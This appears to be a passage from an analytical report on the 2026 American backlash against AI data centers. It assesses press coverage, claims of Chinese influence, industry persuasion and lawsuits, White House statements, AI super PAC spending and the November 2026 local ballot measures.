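AFP's story of 20 May, which appears in The Star's *From graduation boos to voter unease*, is more independent. AFP interviewed Christabel Randolph, who leads a Washington think tank on AI policy. Randolph cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant nearby. AFP also wrote that Ron Gibson had "expressed support" for the Indianapolis data center, which is more accurate than the Journal's statement that he had approved it. AFP was less careful about the attack on Sam Altman's home. It wrote that a young man threw a Molotov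 cocktail at the home, omitting the Journal's "allegedly".

AFP credited its three main polling figures to Semafor's *AI skepticism grows among US youth*, published on 18 May. Axios had used the same figures the day before. One of them, the 70% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, comes from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), which gives 71%. Axios, Semafor, AFP and the newspapers that printed AFP's story therefore all repeated one poll result. SmarterX's *Gallup* also repeated the figure but credited it to the wrong pollster in its summary.

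Automated summaries make this harder to notice. An AI model wrote PulseAugur's *US faces growing rebellion against AI amid protests and declining polls*, which lists two sources, both social media posts quoting the Journal's headline.

The best way to count evidence is to trace each claim to whoever observed it. Counted this way, the Associated Press, the Times, AFP and the Journal each provide separate evidence that people are angry. They provide much less evidence of how many people are angry, because reporters writing about a backlash look for people who are part of it.

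### Whether the press created the backlash

Krugman mainly blames the technology companies for the backlash. He argues that executives predicted terrible job losses partly to impress investors and partly to scare businesses into adopting AI, and that the public believed them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Krugman also thinks people dislike AI because companies force it on them, data centers make its downsides visible, technology companies had already lost the public's trust, and people associate AI with a few very rich men.

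His surveys are good evidence that trust has fallen, and they show that many people oppose data centers. They can't measure how much each cause contributed, and he is inferring the executives' motives. But if he is right about the warnings, journalists spread the fear mostly by quoting the industry accurately.

In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, the technology critic Merchant (2026) argues that the industry is in denial about the backlash. According to Merchant, many executives seemed contrite in the spring but changed almost nothing, and by August some were calling the opposition a "psy-op". Merchant's evidence that the anger is real includes polls and a grand jury's refusal to indict a man recorded on camera destroying surveillance equipment. The evidence that the industry is in denial is weaker because it relies on online posts by selected industry figures. In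 the Journal's report, by contrast, the data center developer Ernest Popescu admitted that the industry's message wasn't working.

Other outlets put more of the blame on critics and headlines, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane did when he complained of negative coverage. PJ Media's *America Hates AI and Politicians Are Lining Up to Exploit That* (2026) argues that AI had wide support until unions, scientists, futurists and some businesspeople persuaded the public to turn against it. That history doesn't fit Pew's surveys, in which people more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered those more excited than concerned two to one in 2021. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) states that alarming headlines about job losses are "clearly" influencing the mood. The Pew survey behind the article measured young people's opinions and can't show that headlines caused them.

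Studies of news content give some support to the argument about alarmist coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to classify 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% of those from China, India and the Middle East.

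But North American news was even more negative about other subjects. In a comparison group of articles that weren't mainly about AI, 41% were negative. North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary message, but the gap shrank to five points once the researchers adjusted for negative tone. American journalists may simply write gloomier news. However, the comparison articles all came from a search for "AI", so they may not represent the news in general. The study also ends well before the events of 2026.

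Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, covers the first half of 2026, when the Journal published its report. CARMA, a media analysis firm, evaluated 6,006 articles from 45 markets in that period. Negative coverage rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, while positive coverage fell from 57% to 47% but remained more common. In CARMA's surveys, public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% over the same period, whereas it should have fallen if coverage were driving opinion. These figures are global, though, and only 400 of the 6,300 people surveyed in 2026 were American.

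Older research found that journalists were too friendly to the AI industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements.

The media must have played some part, because most opponents of data centers can't have learned about them by living beside one. Only a small fraction do, according to Milltown Partners polling reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The interview-based essay *No data centers in my backyard* suggests that people learn from news articles and TikTok videos to connect a local complaint with national anger about corruption and the cost of living, and that Facebook groups then bring those people together.

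The press helped spread the backlash, but that doesn't mean it caused it. Even an accurate article about a rising electricity bill can turn readers against data centers. The wave of coverage in May had no visible immediate effect on answers to YouGov's question about the pace of AI. To measure the influence of news properly, researchers would need to track what the same people read, watch and think for months.

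### Claims of a Chinese campaign

Some investors and politicians say China is behind the opposition to data centers. In mid-May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report blaming Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with alleged Chinese backing. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* repeats the institute's argument and points to Chinese outlets that criticize American data centers. The Chinese coverage shows what the Chinese government would like Americans to think, but it doesn't show that many Americans read it.

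Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge planned data center in Utah, accused the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah of working for China. A spokesperson said he had claimed millions of dollars were involved. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made similar claims about foreign propaganda. Neither man shared conclusive evidence, according to RSN's *Amid Data Center Protests*, a copy of a Washington Post story.

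On 4 June, House Republicans claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence on opposition to data centers in a letter asking the administration to investigate (Portuondo, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, 2026). President Trump rejected the idea the same day (Washington Examiner, *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*, 2026).

There is good evidence of a small Chinese effort. In June OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run by a Chinese technology firm, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said "the debate existed already" and saw no sign that the accounts had succeeded. OpenAI would benefit if people believed its opponents were foreign agents, so its conclusion that most weren't is fairly credible. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns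 at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much."

In August, Elon Musk's social network X identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy in ways that could manipulate the debate. The headline of Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) goes much further than this finding, and further than the article itself, which calls the opposition "very real". The article also cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 points to 61% between early spring and August, but it doesn't connect that rise with the 200 accounts.

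American donors have a better-documented role. The Times reported that the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar have funded some of the established groups that new critics of AI encounter. Several of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety among other causes. The donors' money may help the opposition organize, but some opponents started without it. Bart and Amy Snyder, the Indiana farmers in the Times story, said they hadn't known what a data center was until they learned officials had approved one 300 yards from their home. Bart Snyder sued to stop it and paid for a campaign against the three officials who had supported it.

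## How AI companies and the White House responded

AI companies responded to the backlash with advertising and promises to towns that host data centers, and some developers sued towns that refused them. In March President Trump said data centers needed "PR help". By the end of August he was telling communities that they would end up poor if they didn't want data centers. Public opinion of data centers kept getting worse. Surveys suggest that the industry could explain its benefits better, but also that many people don't trust companies to deliver them.

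### The industry's explanations

Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers", lingering anger at social media companies and negative news coverage.

Extinction warnings don't seem to be the main cause of the backlash. In mid-May, the Rainey Center, a policy organization, asked 1,010 registered voters what concerned them most about AI (*Data Centers*, 2026). Job losses came first with 30%, followed by deepfakes (28%) and cybersecurity (20%). The destruction of humanity and one other answer together drew at most 22%. Many people say they are worried about human survival when a pollster asks directly, but few seem to rank it first.

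The complaint about news coverage is harder to test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* examined how much people had heard about AI and how much they had used it. Using AI more predicted a less negative outlook, but hearing more about it did not. That counts slightly against Lehane, though the survey didn't ask whether what people had heard was negative.

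There is better evidence for distrust of technology companies. Sagatelova and Becker (2026), in *What's in It for Me?*, describe an online focus group of 100 swing voters that the think tank Third Way held in June, and conclude that opposition to data centers had less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, uses a University of Virginia survey and also traces the opposition to distrust of developers, technology companies and the federal government. But neither shows that social media is the reason for the distrust. One Third Way participant objected to data centers themselves, complaining that companies take "massive tax breaks" and then fail to provide the jobs.

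An executive at a Washington conference blamed "cave people" who oppose all development. Polling contradicts this. *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), describes an August poll in which ITIF and the firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about building ten things in their community. New housing was favored by 58% and opposed by 15%, and a warehouse was favored by 44% and opposed by 23%. Only the data center had more opponents (46%) than supporters (26%). The people who speak at zoning hearings may be more hostile to building than the average adult, so the executive could be right about some of them.

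Pollsters disagree about how much of the opposition to data centers comes from dislike of AI. Researchers at the National Security Institute randomly assigned people to judge a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill, and concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three but judged the data center by their opinion of the AI industry. The Salata Institute at Harvard found that the public was less hostile and judged data centers much like other industrial projects. On its scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57.

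Linking data centers to AI probably increases opposition to them only modestly. In ITIF's poll, 33% opposed building more data centers to train AI models, compared with 24% for data centers that handle online banking, video streaming and photo storage. That gap is larger than the one in Change Research's wording experiment, perhaps because ITIF named services that people already like.

Ernest Popescu, the Indianapolis developer, told the same conference that the industry's words didn't match what was happening outside. Polling in Virginia, whose residents have the most experience with data centers, supports his view. In 2023, 69% of voters there said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, but The Spokesman-Review reports that the share fell sharply when pollsters repeated the question. Support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs also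 fell, from 61% to 37%. Rising electricity prices and national news coverage may explain some of the change.

### Advertising

Late in 2025, Meta spent about $6.4 million on television ads in Washington and eight state capitals, according to Techstrong.it. The ads showed diners and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, and presented data centers as a source of local jobs. Caleb Max, who runs a trade group called the National Artificial Intelligence Association, admitted that data centers had "a very bad connotation", Common Dreams reported. His group was offering elected officials a more positive message to use.

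Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the industry's main super PAC, began a larger campaign on 31 August 2026. The group had about $50 million for advertising, local organizing and research, and planned to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It argued that the country could lead in AI while protecting families and the environment. It also praised Texas governor Greg Abbott for making companies pay for what they use, although he had just halted new grid approvals.

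By early September, campaigns and outside groups had also spent more than $45 million on election ads that mentioned data centers, most of them critical, according to an NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026).

There is no sign that the industry's ads improved opinion nationally. Pew found that views of data centers worsened between January and September, though many people were still unsure (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). Opinion might have fallen further without the ads. To find out, a company could advertise in some randomly chosen cities and not others, then survey both.

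### Promises to host communities

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 13 January, is the most detailed set of promises. Microsoft's five promises, none of which concerns noise, are to pay the company's own electricity costs, replace more water than it uses, create local jobs, pay full local property taxes, and fund AI training and local nonprofits.

Microsoft aims for a 40% improvement by 2030 in "water-use intensity", which usually means the water used per unit of electricity. It could meet this target and still use more water in total. If its data centers used twice as much electricity but 40% less water per unit, their total water use would rise by 20%. Its newer designs in Wisconsin and Georgia use closed-loop cooling that needs no drinking water.

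Microsoft plans to replace the water its data centers use partly by repairing leaks in city pipes, which helps residents quickly, and partly by restoring wetlands, which refill groundwater over years. It is also paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer work near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia, so that local customers don't have to. It promised to publish water figures for each region where it has data centers, which would let outsiders check some of these commitments.

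Microsoft's promise on taxes is clearer. It says it won't ask towns to lower their property tax rates. But critics also object to state sales-tax exemptions, which the promise doesn't mention.

Microsoft's main example is Quincy, a farming town in Washington State where it has built more than 20 data centers since 2008. County property tax revenue rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades, and the town has a new medical center and a renovated high school. The company also credits its data centers with cutting Quincy's poverty rate from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. The tax gain is probably real, though inflation accounts for some of it. The poverty claim is weaker, because Microsoft doesn't compare Quincy with similar towns that have no data centers.

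Few towns will get 20 data centers, and the permanent jobs are less impressive than the tax revenue. Microsoft expects to have more than 650 employees and contractors at its data centers across Washington State by the end of 2027. About twice as many people are building them. The permanent jobs come to roughly 30 per data center if Microsoft's only ones in the state are the 20 in the Quincy area, and fewer if it has others.

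Microsoft meant to act on its promises in the first half of 2026. It is unclear how many it has kept.

Other companies made smaller efforts. Google held two open houses in Virginia in July, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026). Mary Finley-Brook, a University of Richmond professor who belongs to an opposition group, said local governments felt "over the barrel" because developers threatened to go elsewhere. SemiAnalysis looked at withdrawn projects and found that some developers do move.

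In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, developers said they would try to meet as many of the city's new zoning rules as they could, although the rules didn't apply to them. The planning commission approved the project 5–0 on 12 November despite residents' opposition. The commission was judging the project under the old rules, so the offer may have made no difference to the vote.

### Lawsuits against local governments

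Developers also went to court, as Related Digital's affiliate had done in Saline Township in 2025. By August 2026 they were "already finding victory", according to the headline of TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. That month, the developers of a planned 100-megawatt data center on a former steel site sued Gibraltar, Michigan, over its moratorium, as Allnutt (2026) reported in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*.

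Some developers argue in federal court that data center moratoriums single them out and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. This argument usually requires showing that the government took away a property right, and the hope of getting a permit may not count as one. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's case partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

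Prologis has a stronger claim in Trenton, Ohio. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the city gave the developer a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt data center in December 2025. In November 2026, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued on 12 November, saying it had already spent more than $42 million. It argues that a developer who has spent heavily in reliance on valid permits has a "vested" right to finish under the old rules. Residents' lawyers want the city to revoke the certificate.

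If Prologis wins, bans like Trenton's will mainly stop projects that don't yet have permits. Opponents would then need to act early, which they failed to do in Festus.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, but its board has started rejecting applications. Two companies have sued the county for denying a data center application and a substation application, Key (2026) reported in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* on 4 December. In Arkansas, a developer sued a newspaper, according to Heatmap News' *All the Data Center News That’s Fit to Print* (2026).

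Lawsuits may get individual data centers built, but they could also confirm residents' belief that companies won't accept a refusal. Lorie Blankenship, who leads an opposition group in Trenton, shared Prologis's complaint on Facebook and wrote that residents should have had a say in approving the project.

### The White House's course

Trump made his remark about "PR help" on 4 March, when technology companies signed the pledge to pay for their own power. The transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026) shows that he was talking about electricity prices. He said people expected a data center to raise their bills, and insisted that "it's not going to happen". He said some communities had rejected data centers for that reason and he expected them to accept them from then on, but opposition rose.

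He also promised that companies building their own power plants would get approvals within two to four weeks, and he praised the Environmental Protection Agency for working fast. The administration has also helped the industry by discouraging states from regulating AI and by asking a court to dismiss the NAACP's case against xAI. Quick approvals may help with power shortages, but they don't give residents a reason to want a data center. They could increase opposition if people think nobody has checked the pollution.

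In May, AFP reported that officials were "starting to retreat" from their support for rapid AI development. Trump had said of AI in April that "we have to be careful with it". AFP's story in The Star cites plans to vet AI models before release, a request that Congress adopt national AI rules, and talks with China about safeguards. These steps mostly concern model safety and would do little about power bills, noise or jobs, so they are weak evidence that the White House was giving way to public anger. National rules could also weaken protection if they replaced stricter state laws.

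Trump's support for data centers remained strong. In July he attacked New York's moratorium and called the taxes and jobs from data centers "LIQUID GOLD", according to *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026). He wrote that Governor Kathy Hochul had "terminated" all data centers in the state, although the moratorium is temporary. He also named Texas among the states that wanted data centers, shortly before Abbott ordered a pause there.

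On 31 August Trump wrote that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Other places would take them, he said, and "if we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports that the post frustrated and confused some of his supporters. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, so he was criticizing a majority view in his party. Republican candidates had spent weeks trying to distance themselves from the issue.

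### Whether persuasion works

Some defenders of data centers think the public is misinformed. In May, Fortune (2026) quoted Wannie Park, whose company manages energy for data centers, blaming "uninformed stakeholders." A July opinion piece in The Daily Signal, *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), argues that the companies have failed to speak up for themselves. In August, the investor Gavin Baker made a more detailed case, arguing that data centers can bring large property tax revenues and work for electricians and plumbers, and that newer cooling systems use much less water. He also wanted those systems to be compulsory, which most of the industry's advertising does not propose.

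They have a point about awareness, since only 9% of voters in the Rainey Center's May poll had heard that the companies had signed the power pledge. When the pollsters told voters that many data centers reuse their cooling water for up to ten years, 37% said this made them more supportive and 6% said it made them less so.

The Rainey Center tested similar arguments in May and July. In May, it asked whether each argument made voters more or less likely to support data centers. In July, it tested the arguments against each other in pairs, according to the center's *Jobs Wins the Argument*.

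| Argument for data centers | Net gain in support, May (points) | Pairings won, July |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar jobs | 35 | 65% |
| Economic growth | 31 | 60% |
| They recycle water and bring their own power | 37 | 57% |
| Lower consumer prices | 33 | 57% |
| Winning the AI race with China | 30 | 40% |
| Keeping data out of China | 24 | 39% |
| Everyday uses such as streaming and email | 26 | 34% |

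The May results probably overstate what advertising can do. Voters reported whether they had changed their minds moments after hearing a favorable statement, without hearing a rebuttal. One statement also included the claims that critics had spread "a lot of lies" and that new data centers don't draw power from the grid, which is untrue of many of them. The July results show which arguments people prefer but don't measure whether any of them changes minds for long.

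They do suggest that warnings about China are a poor choice, though Trump used one in his August post. Similarly, in a German experiment, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, reminding people of the case for keeping computing under national control raised support for data centers only marginally.

Family members, farmers and small business owners were the most persuasive messengers in the July poll, and institutions were weak ones. When Third Way showed its focus group Sam Altman's testimony to Congress, most participants were unconvinced, and one said Altman was "selling his own medicine".

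Critics reply that better explanations won't be enough because people object to what data centers do. Third Way's earlier polling supports this view. Even when the question described data centers that used no water and didn't raise other customers' bills, 43% of respondents supported building them in their state and 41% were opposed. In the Annenberg survey, frequent AI users were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data center (60%) as people who hadn't used AI in the past month (64%).

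Many people also want enforceable promises. In the Rainey Center's May poll, 61% wanted Congress to turn the power pledge into law, while 15% thought a voluntary one was enough. Two-thirds would require developers to sign an agreement on local hiring, infrastructure and payments before building. But a critic quoted in a July Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) said companies that signed the pledge were fighting state efforts to hold them to it.

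In June, University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which would cost about $240 million in a county of 24,000 people. That payment would raise support from about 17% to 59% if everyone acted as they answered, but the question was hypothetical and people might respond differently to a real offer. Of those who didn't support a data center, 22% wanted more than $1 million.

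The city attorney in Festus estimated that the agreement was worth $1.3 billion over its life, or about $108,000 per resident, which is ten times the median price. Voters still removed every incumbent on the ballot, which suggests that the amount of money isn't all that matters. The money would go to public bodies over decades, so voters had to trust officials to collect it and spend it well.

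## What the November 2026 elections showed

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, and Democrats who had promised to restrain the industry won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The ballot measures are good evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but the candidates' victories are weaker evidence because Democrats won almost everywhere and voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. AI super PACs spent about $79 million on congressional races, far less than the Journal's report implied, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost.

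### The 41 local measures

Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or objected to data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

| Voters' decision | Type of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
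| Approved | Partial ban, for example on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | New zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Approved | Public vote required for some large developments | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
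| Approved | Advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected | Advisory statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected | Rezoning for a data center | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Rejected | Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Rejected | Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Rejected | Extra review of some developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

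Harwood is the only exception, and a mild one. The proposed review would have applied to other industrial developments as well as data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), so some people may have voted against it because they didn't want more rules for business in general.

The vote was less broad than the total of 41 suggests. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and the four in Wilmington all concerned land for one proposed data center. Nine were advisory, so officials can ignore those results. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) lists a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage among the measures, so at least one may have affected data centers only indirectly.

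But many of the others have a real effect. Wilmington's voters refused to rezone four parcels for a $6 billion project. In Grove City, a developer now needs voters' approval for any project that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts of power or needs more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Those thresholds are low for a data center, and the rule gives residents a direct vote, which people in Festus and Saline Township never got.

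The margins were wide where local results are available. Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the campaign group Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, that bans passed with more than 70% of the vote in the Ohio communities of Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton. An earlier vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was closer, with 66% approving a rule that makes the city ask voters before it creates large special tax districts, which cities can use to support development (Ballotpedia, *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*).

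Voters had decided six local measures on data centers earlier in 2026 and favored limits in all of them. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, planned more votes for December.

### Why these towns aren't a sample of the country

A town usually votes on a data center only if someone has proposed one or residents fear that someone will, and if opponents are organized enough to force a vote. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. Few local campaigns could collect that many signatures unless the project was already unpopular.

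Opponents of data centers may also have to go to court to get a vote. In Trenton, Ohio, five residents gathered more than twice the signatures required to put a ban on the ballot, but the city council refused to do so. The Supreme Court of Ohio ordered the council to hold the vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

Places with weaker campaigns don't reach a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 signatures and needed about 5,000. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on tax breaks for a data center. A council can also avoid a vote by repealing the ordinance that petitioners have challenged, as Mason, Michigan, did. Conserve Ohio sought a statewide vote on banning data centers above 25 megawatts, which would have been a much better test of general opinion.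 The proposal missed the 2026 ballot, and the group is aiming for 2027, according to Henry in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*.

For these reasons, the 40 results don't mean that 98% of American towns would vote for limits. But selection probably explains where the votes took place better than who won them. In the national UMass poll, about 86% of the people who took a side on a local data center opposed it, which is at least as lopsided as the Ohio results. Among all Republicans in the poll, including those who took neither side, 52% were opposed. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers, Trapnell reported.

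These figures suggest that many towns without a ballot measure would have voted the same way. But opposing a data center in a poll is easier than voting for a permanent ban after hearing a developer's case for jobs and tax revenue. A statewide vote in Ohio would show how much support a ban keeps when its opponents run a well-funded campaign.

### The AI industry's super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The AI industry has two main super PAC networks, which disagree about regulation.

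Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The group launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm has a stake in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, also gave large sums.

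Public First, a network that favors stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

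Sledge found in federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent about 42% of it, $21.3 million, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator seeking the Democratic nomination for a US House seat. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Those figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's $21.3 million, perhaps because the two writers counted different committees.

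Bores came second in June. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat him, but gained little beyond his loss because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the industry's spending shrank. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win can earn a future lawmaker's goodwill, and it improves a super PAC's record. White's *Election results* covers AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. They got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but many of the candidates they backed were already likely to win.

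Their record in competitive races was poor. The table lists some of the AI spending that can be separated from other industries' spending. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
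| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, Republican | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in the primary; $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
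| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |

The Public First network succeeded in Colorado, where it had opposed Evans, but failed in Alabama. Advocates of either approach to regulation could therefore point to a favorable result, but six of these seven races were general elections that Republicans lost in a very bad year for their party. Most of those candidates might have lost without any AI money on either side.

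In South Carolina, the money may have done some harm. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads that portrayed her as caring more about promoting data centers than reducing living costs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In North Carolina, an ad attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Stan reported that by October, Sam Altman was saying AI money in politics was clearly not working.

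### The Journal's "hundreds of millions"

In May, the Journal reported that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterms to fight the backlash. Spending records don't support a figure that high. According to Stan, White's tracker counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

Larger totals usually include cryptocurrency companies, which have their own super PACs and aims. White's $250 million combines AI and crypto spending, so roughly $170 million of it came from crypto. More than $64 million of the crypto money went into Ohio's Senate race, to support the Republican Jon Husted and oppose the Democrat Sherrod Brown. Readers could easily mistake that $64 million for AI money because data centers were so prominent in the race.

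A broader definition of AI spending brings the total closer to the Journal's figure. Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy group, had about $50 million, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Adding both to the $79 million gives about $150 million, although the $20 million was unspent and some of the rest paid for things other than elections. The $79 million also leaves out races for state office, so the industry's full spending was higher by an unknown amount.

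The Journal's phrase may have described what the industry was expected to spend, which was reasonable to report in May. But it was misleading about the purpose of the spending. Public First spent the most on supporting a candidate who wanted stricter rules for AI companies, which hardly counts as fighting the backlash.

### Candidates who campaigned against data centers

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June few politicians supported a pause or ban, even as members of both parties backed away from projects they had once welcomed. That changed over the summer. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account. It had found two such ads from 2020 to 2024.

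Former Democratic staffers run Tech Oversight, and its report urges Democrats to keep using the message, so its claim that the message works deserves some caution. The report's count of the ads is easier to trust because the ads were public. Tech Oversight cites about $60 million in spending on ads about AI and technology companies, while Newsweek says Democrats and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers alone. The two figures can't both be right unless the sources define the ads very differently.

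Ohio had the most prominent contest. Brown, a former senator trying to return, called Husted "the face of data centers", Trapnell reported. One of Brown's ads was about a huge data center under construction in Wood County, and accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted had sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, but it did not pass before the election. Brown won. His message linked data centers to prices and corruption, so even voters with no opinion about AI could agree with it.

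In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. Good Jobs First, a group that studies subsidies, projects that the exemption will cost nearly $3.3 billion, Ruddock reported. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Governor Greg Abbott, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions.

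The Texas governor's race helps test whether data centers decided the outcome, because Abbott had changed position. He halted data center approvals in August and still lost. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, who backed a one-year moratorium according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), lost too. If data centers had decided these races, moving toward the voters' position should have helped both Republicans at least somewhat. Voters may have doubted their sincerity or cared more about something else.

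Georgia's utility commission election is better evidence than any Senate race, because the commissioners approve electricity prices and have little to do with Iran or immigration. Democrats won two of the five seats in 2025, when the effect of data centers on bills was a major issue. Ruddock reported that they won a third in November 2026 and will control the commission for the first time since 1996. Some people will still have voted for a party without paying attention to the office.

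### Whether data centers changed votes

Democrats took both chambers of Congress and, Bonatesta reported, gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, acknowledged that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and that voters were unhappy about high prices and the war in Iran. Perkins (2026), in *Rural Voters Play Decisive Role in Midterm Elections*, adds tariffs and political corruption to these complaints. A winning candidate who opposed data centers might therefore have won on any platform.

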